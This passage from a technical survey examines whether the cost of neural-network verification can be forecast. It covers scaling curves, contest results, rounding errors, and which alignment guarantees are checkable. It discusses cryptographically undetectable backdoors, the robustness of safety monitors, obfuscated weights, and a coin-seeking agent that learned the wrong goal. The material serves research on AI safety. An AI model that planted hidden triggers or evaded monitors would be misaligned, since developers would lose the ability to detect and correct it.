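Between 60 and 100 unstable neurons, the curves never differ by more than about 10%. Running times vary far more than this between queries, so it would take a very large sample to tell which curve is right. But at 1,000 unstable neurons, the predictions differ by a factor of almost a trillion.

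A few measurements at 200 unstable neurons would help much more than many more below 100, because the curves differ by a factor of six at 200. The test would still support a curve only up to that size. Growth could change in larger networks, for example when the bounds become too loose to close any branches early.

One benchmark in the contest uses networks that are too small to be informative. It consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Although verification is NP-hard for networks of this kind, four verifiers solved all 100 queries within the limit of 100 seconds each.

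Applying the SAT method to verifiers is harder than drawing these curves. A generator can produce 3-SAT formulas of any size at the same clause density, so only the size changes. But a larger neural network comes from a separate training run, often on different data. At the same ε, its queries may also be closer to the robustness radius, or further from it, than the smaller network's. A fair comparison would set ε to the same fraction of each image's robustness radius, but that radius is usually too slow to compute.

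It is also unclear how to measure the size of a query. The number of neurons, unstable neurons, inputs, layers or tokens could each determine the running time, and a curve fitted to one of them can fail when another grows. Kaulen, König and Hoos, who studied early stopping, named scaling models for verifiers as future work. Without such models, the most direct evidence comes from networks of different sizes that perform the same task.

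### The same task at different sizes

NN4SysBench is a set of verification queries about networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. For some tasks it includes networks of several sizes. These are results for α,β-CROWN, with ten queries per entry:

| Task | Change in size | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding database records, quickest queries | 3 to 5 hidden layers | 10 solved, 3.1 s | 10 solved, 3.2 s |
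| Finding database records, slowest queries | 3 to 5 hidden layers | 10 solved, 73 s | 7 solved, 93 s |
| Choosing video quality | Small to big model | 10 solved, 5.1 s | 10 solved, 6.0 s |
| Estimating the number of database results | 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer | 10 solved, 12 s | 3 solved, 150 s |

How much a larger network slows verification depends on the query. Adding two hidden layers made almost no difference to the quickest database queries, but three of the slowest ones timed out. Fitting a curve to the quick queries alone would therefore underestimate the effect of depth.

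For the last task, making the layers 16 times wider reduced the number of solved queries from ten to three. The average of 150 seconds presumably counts each timeout at the time limit, so the true average must be higher. More than half of the queries timed out, so the median is also unknown. With two sizes and an unknown median at one of them, these results are compatible with both polynomial and exponential growth.

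Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark for the 2026 contest provides a larger comparison. It uses seven-layer networks with certified training, in a standard and a wide version. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

| Dataset and radius | Timeouts, standard | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
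| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts in the first row and left it unchanged in the second, probably because training for a large radius usually puts much more weight on interval bounds, which keeps neurons stable even when there are more of them. In the first row, the wide network also had lower certified accuracy (60% compared with 66%), although its standard accuracy was almost two points higher.

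### Rankings that reverse

Extrapolation can fail even if the aim is only to choose the better of two methods. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* compared interval bounds with CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network. CROWN gave better results on small models, but interval bounds did better on the larger GPT-2.

König found a similar reversal between datasets in a thesis comparing five CPU-based verifiers with three that use GPUs. For each group, the table gives the number of queries that at least one verifier solved. Tanh networks use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

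| Networks | Queries | Ordinary processors | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| Digits, tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |

For tanh networks, the verifiers on ordinary processors did much better on digits but solved nothing on CIFAR-10. Only one of these five verifiers, VeriNet, could process tanh networks, so the comparison is between VeriNet and two GPU verifiers. The share of queries left unsolved also depends heavily on the verifier. For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the verifiers on ordinary processors left 61% of queries unsolved, while the GPU verifiers left only 5%.

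### Features that stop changing

A predictive model can also fail on large networks because its features reach their maximum values. The unstable fraction U in the Difficulty Profile cannot exceed 1. Interval bounds usually loosen with depth, so nearly every neuron in a deep enough network may count as unstable. U is then close to 1 for both easy and hard queries. Local-region complexity also has a maximum, set by the number of samples.

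The length of the input can have the same effect. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies two-layer, width-64 sequence models, which process inputs such as text one step at a time. For some of them, interval bounds could not prove robustness at any radius once the distance in the sequence reached 128. A feature based on these bounds would be zero at both distance 128 and distance 10,000, so a predictor could not use it to distinguish them. Tighter bounds worked at longer distances on some models. For the models with gates, which control how much information passes from one step to the next, it is an open question whether any method of fixed size can give a guarantee for sequences of unlimited length.

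Random forests add a limit of their own, since they never predict a running time longer than the longest in their training data.

### Rounding in deployed code

Proving a property of the program that runs, including its rounding, is much harder than proving it for an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code with known correct answers. The code ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

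Rounding can break even a simple property. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that relied on this property would be wrong for the program that runs the network, even though it would be correct in exact arithmetic.

Larger models often use shorter number formats to save memory and time. Rounding a number to the 16-bit format BFloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, compared with 0.000006% for the 32-bit format. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A forecast that a proof will take an hour may therefore be accurate for a network computed without rounding but useless to someone who needs a guarantee about the deployed program.

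Rounding also affects which answers count as correct in the data used to train a forecast. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would get points. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly in the stated set. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof.

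### Verifiers that keep improving

Some forecasts prove too pessimistic because verifiers improve. When Katz and colleagues first verified the ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 queries in the contest's version of this benchmark within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and the winner often needed about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of this speedup.

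AI systems have begun to contribute to this progress. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. It solved 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. If an AI system can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, running times measured on today's tools may become out of date sooner than earlier measurements did.

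The growth curve determines how far a faster verifier extends the range of feasible queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes Clip-and-Verify, a new technique in α,β-CROWN that can cut total running time by more than half when proving the stability of controllers. In the example above, where both curves allow 100 unstable neurons in 100 seconds, doubling the speed would raise the limit to 126 on the cubic curve and 118 on the exponential one. A thousandfold speedup would raise it to 1,000 on the cubic curve but only 280 on the exponential one.

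A new algorithm can also change how fast running time grows. If it halved the exponent, the verifier could handle twice as many unstable neurons in the same time, and the speedup would increase with query size. Researchers cannot predict this kind of improvement from the old verifier's running times.

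## For which alignment guarantees could feasibility be predicted?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some guarantees that alignment researchers want are ordinary verification queries, such as "this controller never turns towards the other aircraft". Others, such as "this model never deceives its users", have not yet been formulated as queries, so nobody can estimate how long a verifier would take to check them.

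### Four conditions for a forecast

A running-time model can apply to a guarantee only if

1. someone has stated the property as formulas about the network's inputs and outputs,
2. the input set is bounded, for instance by a range for each number or a maximum number of edits to a text,
3. a sound verifier accepts this kind of network and property, and
4. the verifier has attempted enough similar queries, with both successes and timeouts among them, for a model to learn from.

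Without the first three conditions, there is no verification run to time. Bounds on the inputs matter because most verifiers propagate ranges of values through the network, and an unbounded input gives the neurons it affects an infinite range. The fourth condition matters because a model cannot learn to recognise timeouts from a handful of examples, as the early-stopping experiments showed.

### Five guarantees

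Limits on the output of a small controller meet all four conditions. For ACAS Xu, each input has a physical range and the safety rules are linear inequalities. Some current verifiers solve all of the contest's ACAS Xu queries, so the best forecast for a query about a single decision by a similar controller is that it will finish. A forecast would be more useful for rules that cover many time steps, where each output affects the next input. Running times for single decisions predict the running times of those queries poorly, so a forecasting model would need records of multi-step queries.

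Feasibility could also be predicted for the robustness of a monitor, which raises an alarm when it detects danger in a larger system. "No change of up to ε in each activation turns this alarm off" is a standard robustness query, and a developer can run several hundred such queries to collect training data. Kaulen and colleagues' early stopping worked in a comparable situation, though only for networks that the forests had been trained on. As with other components, the proof would cover only the monitor, not the larger system.

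Suppose we want to verify that a language model's most likely first reply token stays the same when up to k tokens of the prompt change. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a ten-token prompt has 502,560 variants that differ in exactly one token and about 1.1 × 10¹¹ that differ in exactly two. At 100 prompts per second, checking the first set takes 84 minutes and checking the second takes 36 years. Brute force is a complete verifier, and we can calculate its running time by simple multiplication.

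A faster verifier would have to bound the output over many prompts at once. Current verifiers do this only for very small transformers or for parts of larger models, so there are no records of such runs on whole language models. Properties of the entire reply are harder to state. For example, "the reply contains no instructions for making a weapon" needs a classifier to define it, and the proof would be only as reliable as that classifier.

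A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern in the input that makes an otherwise normal network misbehave. If the trigger has to fit inside a small patch of an image, checking that nothing in the patch can change the image's class is an ordinary bounded query. But in general, the trigger could be any text or image and the misbehaviour could take any form, so there is no formal statement to verify and no useful bound.

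Some triggers may be impossible to find even when someone can state what to look for. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no polynomial-time test can detect by querying the network. For some kinds of network, the backdoor is undetectable even to polynomial-time tests that can read all the weights.

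This differs from a slow search, which a better relaxation might speed up and whose running time varies between queries in ways that features can capture. If any quickly computed feature of the weights differed between clean networks and networks with such a backdoor, it could be used to detect the backdoor. A sound verifier can't be fast on the clean networks either, because if it certified them in polynomial time, its failure to certify the others would reveal the backdoor. It must therefore be slow on both, and a model trained on its runs would learn only to predict a timeout every time.

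Honesty does not meet the first condition. A developer can check whether a model answers a fixed list of questions correctly, but a model can be honest and wrong, or answer the listed questions correctly and lie about others. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the formal definition of honesty as an open problem. Its tentative definition is that no small circuit should be much better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones, presumably because the model could have spotted any error that a simple test can spot. This definition covers all small circuits as well as all inputs, so current verifiers could not accept it as a query.

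| Guarantee | Formal statement | Bounded inputs | Verifier | Similar queries | Can anyone predict the running time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits on a small controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few time out | Yes, for single decisions |
| Robustness of a monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same monitor | Yes for new inputs, untested for new monitors |
| Language model under bounded prompt edits | For the next token | Yes | Brute force, for whole models | No | By multiplication, for brute force |
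| Absence of a hidden trigger | For restricted triggers | For restricted triggers | For restricted triggers | Few | Not for triggers hidden by cryptographic means |
| Honesty | No | No | No | No | No |

### The certification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, gives a more general argument for pessimism. Agarwal considers procedures that examine a system and declare it aligned or unaligned. Such a procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, general if it certifies every aligned system and covers every possible input, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the system's size. According to Agarwal, a procedure can have any two of these properties, but three barriers prevent it from having all three.

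Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to write out their reasoning.

The representational barrier concerns networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, changes the activations but not the outputs. Agarwal argues that behaviour in new situations depends on a system's internals, so one of two such networks could be aligned and the other not. A sound verifier must give both the same verdict, which would then be wrong for one of them.

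The informational barrier is that a polynomial-time verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and two networks can agree on all of those inputs but differ on others.

The second and third barriers do not hold for verifiers that read a network's weights. No property can meet the conditions of the trilemma, which require alignment to depend only on the function a network computes and also to differ between two networks that compute the same function. The examples that Agarwal cites involve systems that behave the same on their training data but differently on other inputs. In one, agents trained on a video game where a coin was always at the end of the level learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. The difference became visible only when the coin was placed elsewhere. A verifier whose input set included such levels could distinguish these agents from ones that seek the coin.

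The informational barrier applies to testing. Two networks that agree on every tested input but differ elsewhere must have different weights, and a verifier can use that difference. Interval bounds, for example, are quick to compute yet hold for infinitely many inputs.

If P ≠ NP, the computational barrier is real, but it applies only to the worst case. Concluding that nobody can certify a system worth deploying would also require showing that the relevant queries are among the hard ones. Agarwal doesn't try to show this, and accepts that exponential-time tools are practical for systems of moderate size, which the results of the annual contest support.

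The undecidability result has little bearing on deployed models. They compute with finite precision and accept a limited length of text, so in principle a program could check every input, although there could be so many inputs that this would take longer than the age of the universe.

Verification can be hard even when the inputs are restricted to a bounded set, although Agarwal also suggests that this restriction makes sound verification tractable. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, for example, are hard to verify in the worst case even when every input lies between 0 and 1. A sound verifier that gives up completeness can be fast, as one based on interval bounds is, but it leaves some properties undecided. A developer may find this acceptable, because they need only one useful system that passes and they can train it with the verifier in mind. They would then need to predict the share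 of properties that the fast verifier will leave undecided.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or meets it with at least a stated probability.

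Such a proof could cover outcomes that people care about directly, such as whether a power grid keeps running. A large model could design a small controller and write a proof about that controller, so the proof would not need to cover the large model's weights. A simple trusted program could then check the proof, and checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. A false proof would fail the check even if the large model were untrustworthy.

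Critics mostly doubt the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the most serious threats accurately enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. A valid proof about an inaccurate model can still fail to prevent an accident. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of aircraft and bridges, though those models have been tested for decades and describe much simpler systems.

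A forecast for this programme would have to estimate how long it takes to find a proof about the system and the world model together. Features of the query might predict this if there were enough earlier proofs to learn from. The forecast would also have to estimate how far the world model is from reality. That requires measurements of the world, because the query contains only the model.

### Compact proofs

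The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, doubts that proofs can scale to large networks. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise* points out that a proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

The clearest measurements of this problem come from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to report the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, and then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

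The networks had learned to give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy the number that gets the most attention. One group of proofs uses this explanation to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For anything the explanation leaves out, these proofs assume the worst possible value.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
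|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on one step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third takes only 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses another 25 points. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to small, apparently random parts of the weights that their explanation doesn't cover. These parts hardly affect the network's actual behaviour, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all their errors add up. In a network with many layers, such errors could grow until the bound is useless.

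Here the running time is easy to forecast, because it follows from the proof method and the size of the network. The accuracy that the proof will establish is uncertain. Among the 151 networks, its standard deviation was only 0.9 percentage points for the second proof and 3.3 for the third, so the average over earlier networks would have been a good forecast for another network trained on the same task. For a different task, a forecast would need some measure of how well researchers understand the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations, since more faithful ones lead to tighter bounds. If researchers could estimate an explanation's faithfulness with little effort, it would be a natural input to such a forecast.

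Even a tight bound of this kind is weaker than the guarantees a verifier usually gives. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows the network to fail on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't show which ones.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Testing can also support a guarantee if the user accepts a small chance of error. Suppose a developer tests a system on n inputs drawn independently from some distribution and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

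Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests, however large the system is. If each test takes ten seconds and the developer has 1,000 machines, the testing takes a little over eight hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes almost a year on the same machines.

This simple formula gives the computing time as long as no failures occur. The developer still has to predict how closely the test inputs will resemble deployment inputs, and especially whether deployment will include situations that the tests leave out. A trigger made of ten particular tokens would appear about once in 10⁴⁷ random ten-token prompts, so random testing would not find it, but an attacker who knows the trigger could use it as soon as the model is deployed.

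Better sampling can help estimate the probability of rare failures. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that concentrated on inputs likely to cause the rare event gave the best estimates, followed by methods that analysed the network's internals. Both beat plain sampling.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC hopes to estimate failure rates far below what sampling can detect by analysing how a network works. It would use heuristic arguments, which treat the parts of a computation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. A heuristic argument produces a best guess instead of a bound, and further evidence can overturn that guess. When ARC used this approach on a network from the compact-proofs study, its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

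The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an idealised example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

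The conditions may be connected in a way nobody has noticed. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The reliability of a heuristic argument therefore depends on how thorough the search for such connections was.

ARC needs a way to tell when this search is complete, and proposes measuring how much of a behaviour remains surprising. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise* illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs adds one bit of surprise. The final gate is an "or", which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Describing this takes one bit and lowers the total from 256 bits to about 107. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other,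 so one of the two halves is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and removes all the remaining surprise.

This approach assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the assumption into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform a string of 3n bits in a way that can always be undone. Consider the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If a random circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, it would have this property with a probability of about

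e^(−2ⁿ),

which is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program can recognise every circuit with the property if it also receives a suitable short hint, while for 99% of random circuits no hint would make it accept.

If 99% were replaced by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 99% version still appears to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, this version implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version based on random neural networks. ARC has written that it might abandon this line of research if the conjecture were refuted. But even a proof would show only that short explanations exist, and finding one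 could still take too long.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any input. (An MLP is a feed-forward network in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.) The method describes the activations in each layer by their averages, correlations and similar statistics for larger groups of neurons, then computes how each layer changes these statistics. For networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

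The method also worked for rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event.

For these random networks, researchers can largely forecast feasibility already. The number of operations follows from the width n, the number of hidden layers L and the size K of the largest groups of neurons in the statistics. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

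c(L/n)ᴷ,

where c depends only on K. With K = 3, doubling the width would reduce this limit to an eighth, and doubling the depth would raise it eightfold. A few measurements on small networks could provide a value for c.

Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it still cannot estimate the accuracy of one with 432 parameters as efficiently as sampling does. The random networks with four hidden layers had more than 300,000 weights, so size alone does not explain the difficulty. Training creates structure that a method for random weights doesn't take into account.

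Someone could also hide that structure on purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe programs can be obfuscated so that no polynomial-time observer can tell how they work. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure while training creates it, and aims to do so using at most about as much additional computation as the training itself.

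A forecast for heuristic arguments would have to predict how accurate an estimate will be for a given amount of computation, and how much work it will take to find the explanation. There is little data on either for trained networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director put the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50%. The director also gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, the director expects ARC to have a good chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months.

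### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

AISI wants complexity theorists to work on several of these problems. Its agenda includes proving the no-coincidence conjecture, estimating the probability of rare failures, and finding out when defence against backdoors is possible. Much of the rest concerns debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person or a weaker system can judge claims they could not check alone.

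The agenda does not mention predicting how much computation verification will take. Its closest question concerns a form of debate in which one system makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The existing proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI asks whether exponential time is unavoidable, and whether some natural assumption would allow a polynomial-time version. An answer would describe how running time grows across a class of problems, as the hardness theorems do for neural networks, but a developer would still need measurements to estimate the running time for a particular case.
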